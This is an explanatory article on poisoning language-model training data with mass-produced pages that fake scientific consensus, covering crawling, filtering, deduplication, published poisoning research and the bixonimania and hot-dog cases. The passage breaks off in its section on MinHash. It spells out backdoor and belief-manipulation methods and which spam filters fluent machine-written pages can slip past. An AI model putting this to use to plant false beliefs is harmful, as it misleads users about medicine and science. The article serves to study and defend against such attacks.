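# Poisoning web-crawl training data with mass-produced pages that fake scientific consensus

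## How web pages become training data

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. A model picks up most of what it can state from an enormous collection of text called the training corpus. Its developers do not enter facts by hand. Most of the text in the corpus comes from public web pages. Nobody has read these collections in full, and anyone can publish a web page, so a person who wants to change what models say about a subject might publish pages for them to learn from. Security researchers use the term "data poisoning" for placing text in training data to change the resulting model.

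A single attacker could conceivably try to poison training data by publishing many web pages that falsely claim agreement among scientific experts. Whether these pages could change a model depends on how web pages become training data, a process that excludes text at several stages.

### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it works through the corpus and at every position estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. In the sentence "At sea level water boils at 100 degrees Celsius", a partly trained model might give "Celsius" a probability of 0.60 after the word "degrees". The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, which here is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If the model had given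 "Celsius" a probability of only 0.05, the penalty would have been about 3.0. The program shifts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats the process on more text. Training lowers the average of these penalties, which for a text of T tokens is −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

The same arithmetic applies to a page where someone has written that water boils at 80 degrees. The penalty measures how far the model's estimate is from the text, and the formula has no term for whether the text is true.

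### The route of a single page

Many developers release a model's weights but not its training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, publishes both. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of building the institute's models in enough detail to trace a web page through the process. Suppose someone put a page online in the spring of 2024.

A crawler, a program that goes from address to address and saves copies of what it finds, must first visit the page. Common Crawl, a non-profit, runs the main public archive of such copies. It has operated since 2007 and collects publicly accessible pages with a crawler named CCBot, as PPC Land reports in *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. It releases a new archive about once a month. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the August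 archive holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, and that 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. Any given crawl may miss a particular page.

The crawl is then curated into a corpus through text extraction, filtering and deduplication. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2024. They extracted the text from the page code. Rule-based filters, for spam and language among other things, cut the collection to 38.8 billion documents, and deduplication cut it to 9.7 billion. Two small classifiers sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and the team selected from these groups, favouring the higher tiers. The training mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents.

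That is about one document in eighty, but the figure is a poor guide to our page's chances. The archives contain many pages several times over, because the crawler returns to the same sites, and the filters also removed everything that was not in English. An ordinary English page that exists in one copy therefore had better odds than one in eighty, though we can't tell from the totals how much better.

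If the page got through, it would join a finished mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76.1% of them, and most of the rest came from academic PDFs and program code. An average web page contributed about 1,400 tokens, or roughly one part in four billion. The larger of the two Olmo 3 models, with 32 billion weights, trained on 5.5 trillion of these tokens in batches of about 8 million. The training program therefore adjusted the model's weights well over half a million times, and one page would contribute to very few of those adjustments.

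Two shorter stages followed. In midtraining, the model trained on another 100 billion tokens, which combined the highest-quality pretraining data with material on mathematics, code and question answering. The last stage trained it to handle long documents. A planted page that scored well for quality could therefore appear again late in training, in a much smaller corpus.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave as an assistant. Developers then post-train the model to act as one. They give it example conversations to imitate, then pairs of answers from which it learns to favour the better one, and finally tasks with rewards for success. Post-training ordinarily doesn't use newly crawled pages, but it starts from weights that already carry any effect a page had during pretraining.

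Training the 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including nine days of post-training. The web archives stopped at the end of 2024 and the models came out in late 2025, so even an attacker whose page was among the last collected would have waited nearly a year before it could affect users.

### Backdoors and belief manipulation

Researchers have studied poisoning with two different goals. One is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. The model might then produce nonsense or comply with a request that it would otherwise refuse. The other is belief manipulation, which needs no trigger and aims to change what a model asserts or prefers in ordinary use. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied belief manipulation with pairs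 of rival brands such as Citroën and Renault. They added text favouring one brand to the training data, then measured whether the trained model gave a higher probability to sentences ranking that brand above its rival than to the same sentences with the names swapped.

Pages that fake a scientific consensus aim at belief manipulation, which limits what the better-known results on backdoors can show about them. Souly and colleagues (2025), cited by Graf and colleagues, needed only about 250 planted documents to create a backdoor. But a backdoor attacker can choose a trigger phrase that hardly occurs anywhere else, whereas a false claim about a vaccine has to compete with all the honest pages on that vaccine.

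### Planted text that a chatbot only looks up

Planted text can also alter a chatbot's answer without changing the model's weights. Many chatbots search the web when they answer a question. The system adds text from the pages it finds to the user's question, and the model draws on that text in its reply. This process is called retrieval, and people often mistake its effects for those of poisoned training data.

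The best-known case dates from February 2026. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that does not exist and put himself first. According to his account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews at the top of Google Search and ChatGPT were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later, while Claude did not. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had acted on a tip that people were apparently doing the same thing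 all over the internet.

The title of the Schneier post does not fit the case, because nobody can crawl the web, build a corpus, pretrain a model on it and release the result in under 24 hours. Retraining is also an unlikely explanation for why the answers shifted after a one-line edit. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione* gives a more plausible explanation, that chatbots search the web when their training data hold no answer. Specialists also blame live search, according to *Cum faci AI-ul să mintă* in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. A single page could dominate the subject because there was almost no search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists, as Gizmodo observed in *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

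Chatbots pick up corrections through retrieval just as fast. Less than four hours after the Schneier post went up, a reader pasted an answer from the chatbot Grok below it. The answer described Germain's article as deliberately fake and mentioned the post itself.

A retrieved page affects a model's answers only while it stays online and the search system keeps selecting it, and the company that runs the search can change the selection. Jurnalul reports that Google announced policy changes after the BBC's coverage. Text that has shaped a model's weights continues to affect its answers after the page disappears, and those answers come without a link that a reader could inspect. Removing that effect may require the developer to retrain the model from scratch. However, an attacker who targets training data waits many months and cannot know whether the text was included.

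The same page may take both routes. A crawler could collect Germain's article for a future corpus, which would also contain the many news reports that exposed it.

### From known datasets to the open web

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do so. One applies to image collections, many of which developers distribute as lists of web addresses with captions, so that each user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the domains on these lists had expired, and anyone who buys such a domain controls what later downloads from it contain. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of images each. The team bought some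 of the domains, counted the requests that arrived and answered them with an error message. They also replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, with doctored ones in a private copy of LAION-400M. The model trained on that copy misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

The other attack targeted text. Developers who want Wikipedia's text use one of the copies that its operator, Wikimedia, produces twice a month on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before an article is copied stays in the copy, even if an editor removes it from the live article minutes later. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of editing records to estimate that timed edits could affect 6.5% of the documents in the English Wikipedia, without accounting for edit limits or account bans. They made no edits themselves and informed Wikimedia before publication. They found no evidence that anyone had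 actually carried out the expired-domain attack.

Poisoning Wikipedia now affects only a small share of training data. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words that trained BERT, an early Google language model. In Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.067% of the documents in the pool (6.67 million of 9.97 billion) and 0.04% of the tokens in the final mix. Graf and colleagues use this share to argue that the earlier work left most pretraining data unexamined.

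Wikipedia is a small source, but it could still be used for poisoning. If timed edits did reach 6.5% of its 6.67 million documents, they would affect more than 400,000, far above the number that sufficed for a backdoor. Wikipedia is less suited to faking a consensus, because the claim needs to appear on many sites that look independent of one another, and Wikipedia is one site with watchful editors. The open web has no such editors. Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents in the Dolma 3 pool, and Carlini and colleagues point out that it has neither a trusted reference copy nor a curator who could detect malicious changes.

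### What the attack needs

Someone who edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot, or buys a domain on a published list, knows which dataset the planted material will enter. Someone who publishes on the open web gives up that knowledge, and the attack then depends on six premises, all of which have to hold:

1. A crawler finds the pages and saves them.
2. Curation keeps them, although its filters exist to remove spam and its deduplication removes near-copies.
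3. Enough of them remain to make a difference against everything else in the corpus on the same subject.
4. The model learns the claim as true, and not merely as something that certain pages assert.
5. The effect persists through the later stages of training, up to the assistant that people use.
6. Neither the developers nor the model discount the pages for their false authority, for instance because the experts they cite do not exist or never agreed.

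## What a fake scientific consensus is

A scientific consensus exists when most people competent to judge a claim accept it and have reached that view at least partly independently. Someone who knows nothing about kidneys can reasonably rely on what kidney specialists agree on, because specialists who reach the same answer in different hospitals, with different patients and methods, are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Anyone who fakes a consensus exploits this trust in expert agreement.

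### What ten reports are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the independence matters. In its simplest form it works with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is the likelihood ratio of one report: the probability that the report would appear if the claim were true divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%, and each report is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 2 to 100. Ten independent reports multiply the starting odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises them to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

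Suppose that one author wrote all ten reports. The first still doubles the odds. The other nine would have followed whether the claim was true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The final odds are 1 to 50, a probability of about 2%. A reader who mistakes the author for ten people overestimates the odds by a factor of 512.

Real research falls between these extremes, because scientists share data, instruments and teachers, and read each other's papers. If the ten reports came from three research groups that each repeated their own result, the final odds would be 8 to 100.

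The possibility of forgery also makes honest agreement weaker evidence. Suppose a true claim has a 50% chance of attracting ten honest reports, and a false claim has a chance 1,024 times smaller. Suppose also that for one claim in a hundred, true or false, somebody fabricates ten reports that look exactly like honest ones. The probability of seeing ten matching reports is then about 0.505 if the claim is true (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) and about 0.0105 if it is false. The reports therefore multiply the odds by 48 instead of 1,024, which raises starting odds of 1 to 100 to roughly 1 to 2. If a reader could establish that ten different people had written the reports, the odds would be about 10 to 1 again.

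### What a forger can invent

A forger can invent the expert, the finding or the number of people who agree. In Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, the social scientists Jonathan Goodman and Mariam Rashid describe a demonstration of the first two. At an event in Cambridge, four speakers presented research and the audience voted on who was deceiving them. Jack was an actor posing as a climate researcher, and Joyce was a real researcher presenting falsified results. Both received fewer votes than the two honest speakers. One audience member distrusted an honest speaker because her data seemed too good to be true.

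A scientific consensus is fake when somebody misrepresents how many independent experts hold a view, whether or not the view is correct. This doesn't require false identities or false data. For example, someone could take three real researchers with an honest result and present them as the whole field.

The number of web pages supporting a claim is a poor measure of how many experts accept it, even when none of the pages are fake. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates how many documents in open training corpora support disputed medical claims. It estimates that 46,000 documents in Dolma, a predecessor of the corpus behind Olmo 3, support the claim that vaccines cause autism. For Gerson therapy, a diet promoted as a cancer cure, the supporting share is 52% in Dolma and 57% in RedPajama, another open corpus. Oncologists are not evenly divided over Gerson therapy, so its supporters presumably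 write about it more than its critics do.

Fake consensus pages are many web pages, all produced by a single person or organisation, that present a claim as the agreed view of independent experts.

### Borderline cases

A doctor who opposes a vaccine and writes forty articles about it under her own name is not faking a consensus. She is a real expert stating her own view, and readers can see that all forty articles are hers. They would become fake consensus pages if she published them under forty names or claimed in them that most doctors agreed with her. Filter designers need this distinction because removing honest minority views from a corpus would make open disputes look settled.

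Satire can include an invented expert and finding without any intent to deceive. On 1 April 2006 the BMJ, a British medical journal, described "motivational deficiency disorder", a form of extreme laziness, and credited the discovery to a neurologist who does not exist. The joke was part of a campaign against marketing ordinary complaints as diseases. The date was a clue for human readers, but pretraining does not distinguish jokes from serious reports.

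When two hundred news sites print the same press release, nobody has lied about the number of sources, but a reader who counts each page as a separate report still overcounts them, like a reader who mistakes one author for ten. The sites would be faking agreement only if they presented the text as their own reporting.

Paper mills are businesses that sell manuscripts, often with fabricated data, to researchers who need publications. The buyers are real people with real research jobs, so checking their names doesn't expose the fraud. The findings are false, but they seldom form a consensus because a mill writes about whatever its customers work on. If a company paid a mill for fifty papers supporting one drug, those papers would form a fake consensus even if the researchers named on them were real.

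False quotation also uses real names, but a remark invented for one professor fakes only that person's opinion. Listing thirty real professors as supporters of a claim they never endorsed fakes a consensus. Such a list is harder to expose than a list of invented people, because every professor on it has a university page and a publication record.

The Oregon Petition misled people about how many experts supported it, though few or none of its signatories were invented. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, began collecting signatures from Americans against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. The petition denied that there was convincing evidence that human emissions would cause catastrophic heating of the atmosphere. The organisers sent it with a letter from Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences,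 and an article laid out like those in the Academy's own journal. The Academy publicly stated that it had nothing to do with the petition and that its journal had not published the article. The organisers eventually claimed more than 31,000 signatures, about 9,000 of them from people with doctorates. Signatories needed only a first degree in a scientific subject, and engineering and medicine counted. The organisers' own breakdown by field lists 39 climatologists.

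Most of the signatories were probably real and meant what they signed. The organisers misled the public by counting people with no expertise in climate as experts, and by giving the total without saying that millions of people could have signed. The signatures were also hardly independent, because people had received the same article and signed the same text. This was one document with many signatures, so it doesn't meet the definition of fake consensus pages, but it gave the same false impression of expert agreement.

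### The bixonimania experiment

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease to test whether chatbots would repeat it. They called it bixonimania and described it as a pink discolouration of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report in Nature, they published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before peer review.

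The team left many warnings that the disease was fake. "Mania" is a psychiatric term that no eye specialist would use for such a condition. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that Google Translate renders the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "the Lying Loser". Neither his university nor its city exists. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), puts the frequency of the disease at 1 in 90,000 people and describes software that detects it with 92% accuracy. It adds that this is an impressive feat, since the entire paper is made up. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on fifty "made-up individuals". It thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding and mentions the foundation's work in advanced trickery.

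Specialists had other reasons to be suspicious. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. The trial includes people with skin types Q and Z, but the scale runs from I to VI.

The team faked signs of agreement as well as the expert and the finding. The first paper cites a research foundation and an international task force for bixonimania. The second cites three journal articles, supposedly from 2023 and 2024, that name the disease in their titles. The team coined the name in March 2024, so these articles must be invented too.

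Chatbots began repeating the claim within weeks. Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. According to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*, Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose, gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000.

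Some of these answers came from questions that already contained the word "bixonimania", and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only her symptoms, the chatbot first went through conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It brought up bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

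The disease also entered the medical literature. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. They describe bixonimania in one sentence of their discussion as an emerging form of the condition. Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after Nature had contacted the journal. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the journal did so because the article contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and the researchers disagreed with the decision.

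Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the disease more credible to the chatbots, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. But the three real dermatologists who cited the preprint had repeated it without observing the disease in anyone, so their sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the disease exists. The preprint server withdrew the second paper on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it. The withdrawal page, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), refers to fabricated content but still lists the invented authors.

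### Did the chatbots learn the disease or look it up?

The dates make web retrieval the more likely source of the chatbots' 2024 answers about bixonimania, but much of the coverage treats it as a case of poisoned training data. Hindustan Times reported that the chatbots "had absorbed" the fake material. Osmanovic Thunström herself explains the result through Common Crawl, which developers use to build models, although she also mentions that chatbots take real-time information from the internet.

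To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024. The preprint server received the first paper, by "Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues" (2024), two days later and put it online on 26 April. If To Vima's date is right, Copilot could have drawn only on the blog posts, which were about a month old. A month is far too short for the posts to reach a released model through pretraining, but a search engine can index a new page in hours. Microsoft says its current workplace version of Copilot turns a user's prompt into a short query for Bing, its search engine. The Copilot of April 2024 was an earlier product, but it already carried Bing's name.

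The evidence for ChatGPT is more direct. In the week of 12 April 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo to paying ChatGPT users, whose training data ended in December 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). OpenAI had stated a cutoff of April 2023 for the earlier version. Neither version can have learned the word in training, because Osmanovic Thunström's team first published it in March 2024.

A chatbot may also describe a fake condition without having retrieved or trained on anything about it, because language models often elaborate on an unfamiliar term in a question as though it were real. Copilot could have made up its remark about an intriguing, rare condition in this way. But this doesn't explain the answers to users who described only symptoms, because a model would not arrive at the word "bixonimania" by chance. It also doesn't explain Perplexity's figure of 1 in 90,000, which appears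 in the abstract of the first preprint. Retrieval is the obvious explanation for that figure, since Perplexity promises users content "sourced from the Web in real time", as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web. So why don't they?* notes.

Answers from 2025 onwards could plausibly come from a model's training, since developers could by then have included the preprints and the Cureus article in new datasets. The simplest test would be to ask a model about the disease with web search switched off. Osmanovic Thunström does not mention such a test in her account to Scientific American.

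Chatbots gave reporters conflicting answers about bixonimania in 2026. Around the time of the Nature report, Perplexity was still describing it as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT judged it probably made-up or fringe, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. The outlet's reporter then described dark circles or sore, itchy eyes to Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. None of them mentioned the disease, and all three denied that it was real when asked about it by name. They may have found the news coverage through search. About a month after the Nature report, ChatGPT did not recognise the word when the Hindustan Times columnist asked about it, and suggested a misspelling. A model that had never learned the term and did not search for it would probably answer this way, but this is a single reply.

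The experiment used only four documents. Osmanovic Thunström said she had not run anything like a mass campaign and had expected the blog posts to be too few to register. The documents also had no honest pages to compete with, unlike a false claim about measles.

### Machine-written papers in Google Scholar

Osmanovic Thunström consulted physicians and patients beforehand and filled her papers with warnings. Other people publish machine-written papers without disclosing it. For *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) looked for such papers in Google's academic search engine, which indexes papers automatically and does not check their quality. They searched for stock phrases that ChatGPT often produced at the time, such as a reference to its last knowledge update, and examined 227 papers that contained them. In 88 of these, the authors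 had declared their use of ChatGPT or had a legitimate reason for the phrase.

The remaining 139 papers showed undeclared and possibly deceptive use. Journals outside the established indexes published 89 of them, and indexed journals published 19. The rest were 19 student papers and 12 working papers. Seventy-nine of the 139, or 57%, dealt with health, the environment or computing.

The true number was higher, because the search missed authors who had deleted the phrases. A leftover phrase proves that someone pasted in a chatbot's text without reading it carefully, but the data in the paper may still be real. These papers also came from many authors on many subjects, so they resemble the output of paper mills more than a fake consensus.

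Text that looks like research can enter a scholarly index with obvious traces of a chatbot still in it. Haider and colleagues found several copies of most of the papers they studied, on repositories, archives and social media. Each copy gives a crawler another chance to collect the same text, and a reader who finds several may mistake them for separate sources.

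## How spam is removed from a web crawl

Common Crawl decides whether to collect a web page, and a developer who uses the archive then decides whether to keep it. Both handle billions of pages, so they rely on automatic rules that measure features such as links, line lengths and repeated phrases. These rules are not designed to check whether a page is true.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl collects only a sample of the web. Nagel, an engineer at the organisation, reports in the slide deck *Common Crawl* (2023) that an average monthly crawl contains links to more than 25 billion different addresses. The crawler works from a list of about 4 billion and fetches about 3 billion pages.

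The crawler finds addresses through links on pages it collected the month before, a short preliminary crawl that starts from home pages, and sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. It keeps the addresses in a private database, so outsiders can't look up whether an address is waiting for a visit. Nagel confirmed to Stegrell (2023) that the database is not public in *Mixture of questions*, a thread on the organisation's mailing list.

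In a reply to Thrush's *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (2022), Nagel explained how the crawler picks addresses from this database. Each address has a score, which rises slightly for each day since the crawler last visited it, and by more if the crawler has never visited it. The score falls for each day since the crawler last saw a link to the address. The crawler skips addresses that score below a threshold and deletes those it has not seen anywhere for 13 months. It then picks each site's highest-scoring addresses, up to that site's limit.

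The limit depends on how the rest of the web links to the site. When Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, asked about the method, Nagel called it a stratified sample in which a domain's rank sets the size of its share. The rank comes from a measure called harmonic centrality, for which Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives this formula:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), summed over all other domains u

Here d(v,u) is the number of links in the shortest chain from domain u to domain v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no chain of links to v adds nothing.

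Common Crawl compares harmonic centrality with Google's PageRank, in which each domain divides its score among the domains it links to: PR(v) = Σ PR(u)/L(u), where L(u) is the number of links on u. Spammers can inflate PageRank by setting up many sites that link to one another. Common Crawl considers harmonic centrality harder to manipulate, and an example suggests why. A thousand spam domains that link to a site add 1,000 to its harmonic centrality, while 60 million domains that can reach a well-known site in an average of about four links add roughly 15 million.

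According to Nagel's slides, a top-ranked domain could contribute up to 35 million addresses in 2022, while a domain ranked below 64 million, or one the crawler had never seen, could contribute up to 1,000. Someone who put 100,000 pages on a new domain could therefore get at most 1% of them into a crawl, but the limit would not affect a new site with twenty pages. In the August 2026 archive, the average host supplied about 53 pages.

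It is unclear how well the ranking selects good pages. In Behrendt (2022), *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, Greg Lindahl, who had worked on the search engine blekko, wanted an independent measurement. Nagel agreed, and said he could not tell whether Common Crawl's ranks were better or worse than other public rankings. People who optimise websites for search engines have started to follow Common Crawl's ranks. Common Crawl has described a free tool that shows the rank history of about 18 million domains, and the tool's users treat that history as a guide to a site's visibility to AI systems.

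### Robots.txt and link spam

Site owners can keep crawlers out with robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of a site a crawler may visit. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Common Crawl obeys this file and waits a few seconds between requests to the same site. It has also set up a registry for owners who want to opt out, as its director reports in *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026).

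Common Crawl warns that its archive tends to underrepresent highly ranked domains because its crawler obeys robots.txt and requests pages slowly. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) names Facebook and the New York Times among the sites that block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Robots.txt also keeps out some clutter, such as search pages and comment threads. But anyone who publishes pages for models to learn from has no reason to block the crawler, and each newspaper that blocks it keeps out honest text that would have competed with those pages.

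Common Crawl tolerates some spam. In slides, Nagel describes spam as part of the web and says it is fine for the data to contain some. The Mozilla Foundation notes that the organisation also leaves hate speech in the archive so that researchers can study it. Common Crawl acts against spam mainly when crawling it takes a lot of resources. In October 2017, the crawler collected 56 million pages, 1.5% of that month's crawl, from a cluster of spam sites across 70,000 domains. Those pages linked to 2.5 billion subdomains, each of which the crawler would have had to look up separately.

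Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains per domain and looking for clusters of spam sites. One test multiplies a domain's rank by its number of known subdomains, and a high product suggests spam. In 2021 the most suspicious domain ranked about 34 millionth but had almost a million subdomains, for a product of 34 trillion. The blogging service Blogspot had over five million subdomains but ranked 24th, so its product was only 124 million. Once the engineers have found a few spam domains, they find the others by looking for groups of sites that all link to one another.

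This test detects huge networks of machine-made addresses from their link patterns, without examining the text. A few dozen sites of ordinary size would not stand out. Blocking can also shut out legitimate sites. According to a Common Crawl erratum, a faulty entry in its exclusion list did this to a number of domains from September 2022 until October 2023.

A filter can no longer treat machine-written text as rare, because a large share of what the crawler collects is at least partly machine-written. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives and corrected the results for the software's errors. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained passages that a language model had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected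 domains and 27.5% on the least connected. Many of these pages are honest. A plumber, for example, may use a chatbot to write a page about boilers.

### From C4 to Dolma 3

Current corpora still use many early methods of filtering Common Crawl, although the emphasis has moved from hand-written rules to learned classifiers. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) summarises the older methods. For GPT-2, OpenAI relied on Reddit users to select pages, collecting those linked in posts with a score of at least 3. For GPT-3, it used Common Crawl and trained a classifier to recognise pages resembling the GPT-2 collection, Wikipedia and books.

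Google used simple rules to filter a single crawl from 2019 for its C4 corpus. DeepMind, also owned by Google, wrote more rules for MassiveText, the corpus behind its Gopher model. The RefinedWeb corpus was filtered with an adapted version of those rules. Penedo and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face combined most of these rules in FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) lists the filtering steps for another corpus, DCLM-baseline, as RefinedWeb's rules followed by a learned classifier. Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, was also filtered with both rules and classifiers.

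| Corpus | Rules on text | Removal of copies | Learned quality classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Punctuation, short lines, forbidden words | Repeated three-line passages | None |
| MassiveText (Gopher) | Word counts, common words, repetition | Near-copies | None |
| RefinedWeb | Adapted from MassiveText | Near-copies and identical passages | None |
| FineWeb | MassiveText, most of C4, three new rules | Near-copies within each crawl | Only in the FineWeb-Edu version |
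| DCLM-baseline | RefinedWeb's | Yes | Yes |
| Dolma 3 | Blocklists, length, symbols, repetition | Copies across all crawls | Yes, with 20 quality tiers |

Penedo and colleagues tested each candidate step by training small models, with 1.71 billion weights, that differed only in their training data. They kept the step if the models did better on standard tests, which included school science questions and common-sense reasoning. They trained more than 70 models for these comparisons. A filter that let through thousands of false pages about a rare eye condition would have passed as long as the scores on these tests did not fall.

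### Text extraction, blocklists and language

The archive stores the code of each page, which includes menus, cookie notices and advertisements. Extraction software estimates which part is the main text and discards the rest. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found that it retained too many menus. They used a program called trafilatura instead, and models trained on its output scored higher.

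Extraction removes clutter but does not assess the main text. It also discards some of what a human reader would use to judge an unfamiliar site. The archive does not include the images or style sheets that give a page its appearance, and extraction leaves little besides running text, so a university's page and a stranger's imitation of it look more alike in a corpus than in a browser.

Next, the developer removes pages whose addresses are on a blocklist. FineWeb's list targets adult sites. A blocklist can remove a known bad site completely with almost no computation, but it has no effect on unlisted sites. In 2024, the Mozilla Foundation criticised popular filtered versions of Common Crawl for using simplistic methods that were often aimed mainly at pornography.

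Language identification comes next. FineWeb uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that a page is in English, and keeps pages that score at least 0.65. Graf and colleagues used the same threshold when they reproduced the filters of Dolma 3, and also required each page to contain at least two very common English words. These checks remove non-English pages and strings of random characters, but they let through fluent English regardless of its content. The classifier makes more mistakes in other languages, especially in distinguishing closely related ones such as Czech and Slovak.

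### Rules on length and repetition

The next filters count words, lines and symbols. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of machine-written text, reports that Gopher's rules reject pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words. Other rules reject pages with too many symbols, too few common words or too much repetition. C4's rules discard pages that contain a curly bracket, which usually indicates program code, or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum".

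C4 also dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. This worked well in FineWeb's experiments, but it removed about 30% of all tokens, so Penedo and colleagues looked for something less wasteful. They calculated more than fifty statistics for a good sample and a bad sample of the same 2013 crawl, then tested the 16 most promising cut-offs. They kept three. FineWeb rejects a page if:

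- no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together these rules removed about 22% of the tokens, and the models' average score rose by about one percentage point.

Rules based on punctuation, line length and repetition catch lists of search terms with no full stops, navigation menus made of short lines, and crude spam that repeats a phrase dozens of times. Ordinary paragraphs pass because they have none of these features. The rules were a reasonable defence when most automatic text was clumsy, but language models write complete sentences by default, so spam they generate can pass too.

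The same rules discard a lot of good text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested filters on 2,000 genuine documents from the manuals of seven open-source software projects. FineWeb's filters kept 0.3% of them, and C4's kept about half. Manuals are full of commands, lists and short lines, and the paper concludes that the filters removed them for their format. *DeGenTWeb* does not use Dolma's rule against pages with many unpunctuated lines because the rule excluded many valid texts. According to *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), simple rules also often leave substantial amounts of low-quality text. A language model that labelled FineWeb line by line still found text such as copyright notices and stray formatting.

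### How MinHash finds copies

Many web pages are copies of other pages. News sites republish agency reports, shops share product descriptions, and some sites mirror others entirely. Nagel named near-duplicates as a more serious problem when Behrendt's correspondents debated which low-value pages matter. For Dolma 3, deduplication removed three of every four documents that had passed the earlier filters.

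Exact copies are easy to find, but a copied article usually has a new headline, date or footer. Most developers therefore use MinHash, which estimates how much wording two pages share. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Gopher, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers used it.

FineWeb's version begins with every run of five consecutive words on a page. If A and B are the sets of runs on two pages, their similarity is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs that occur on either page:

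s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

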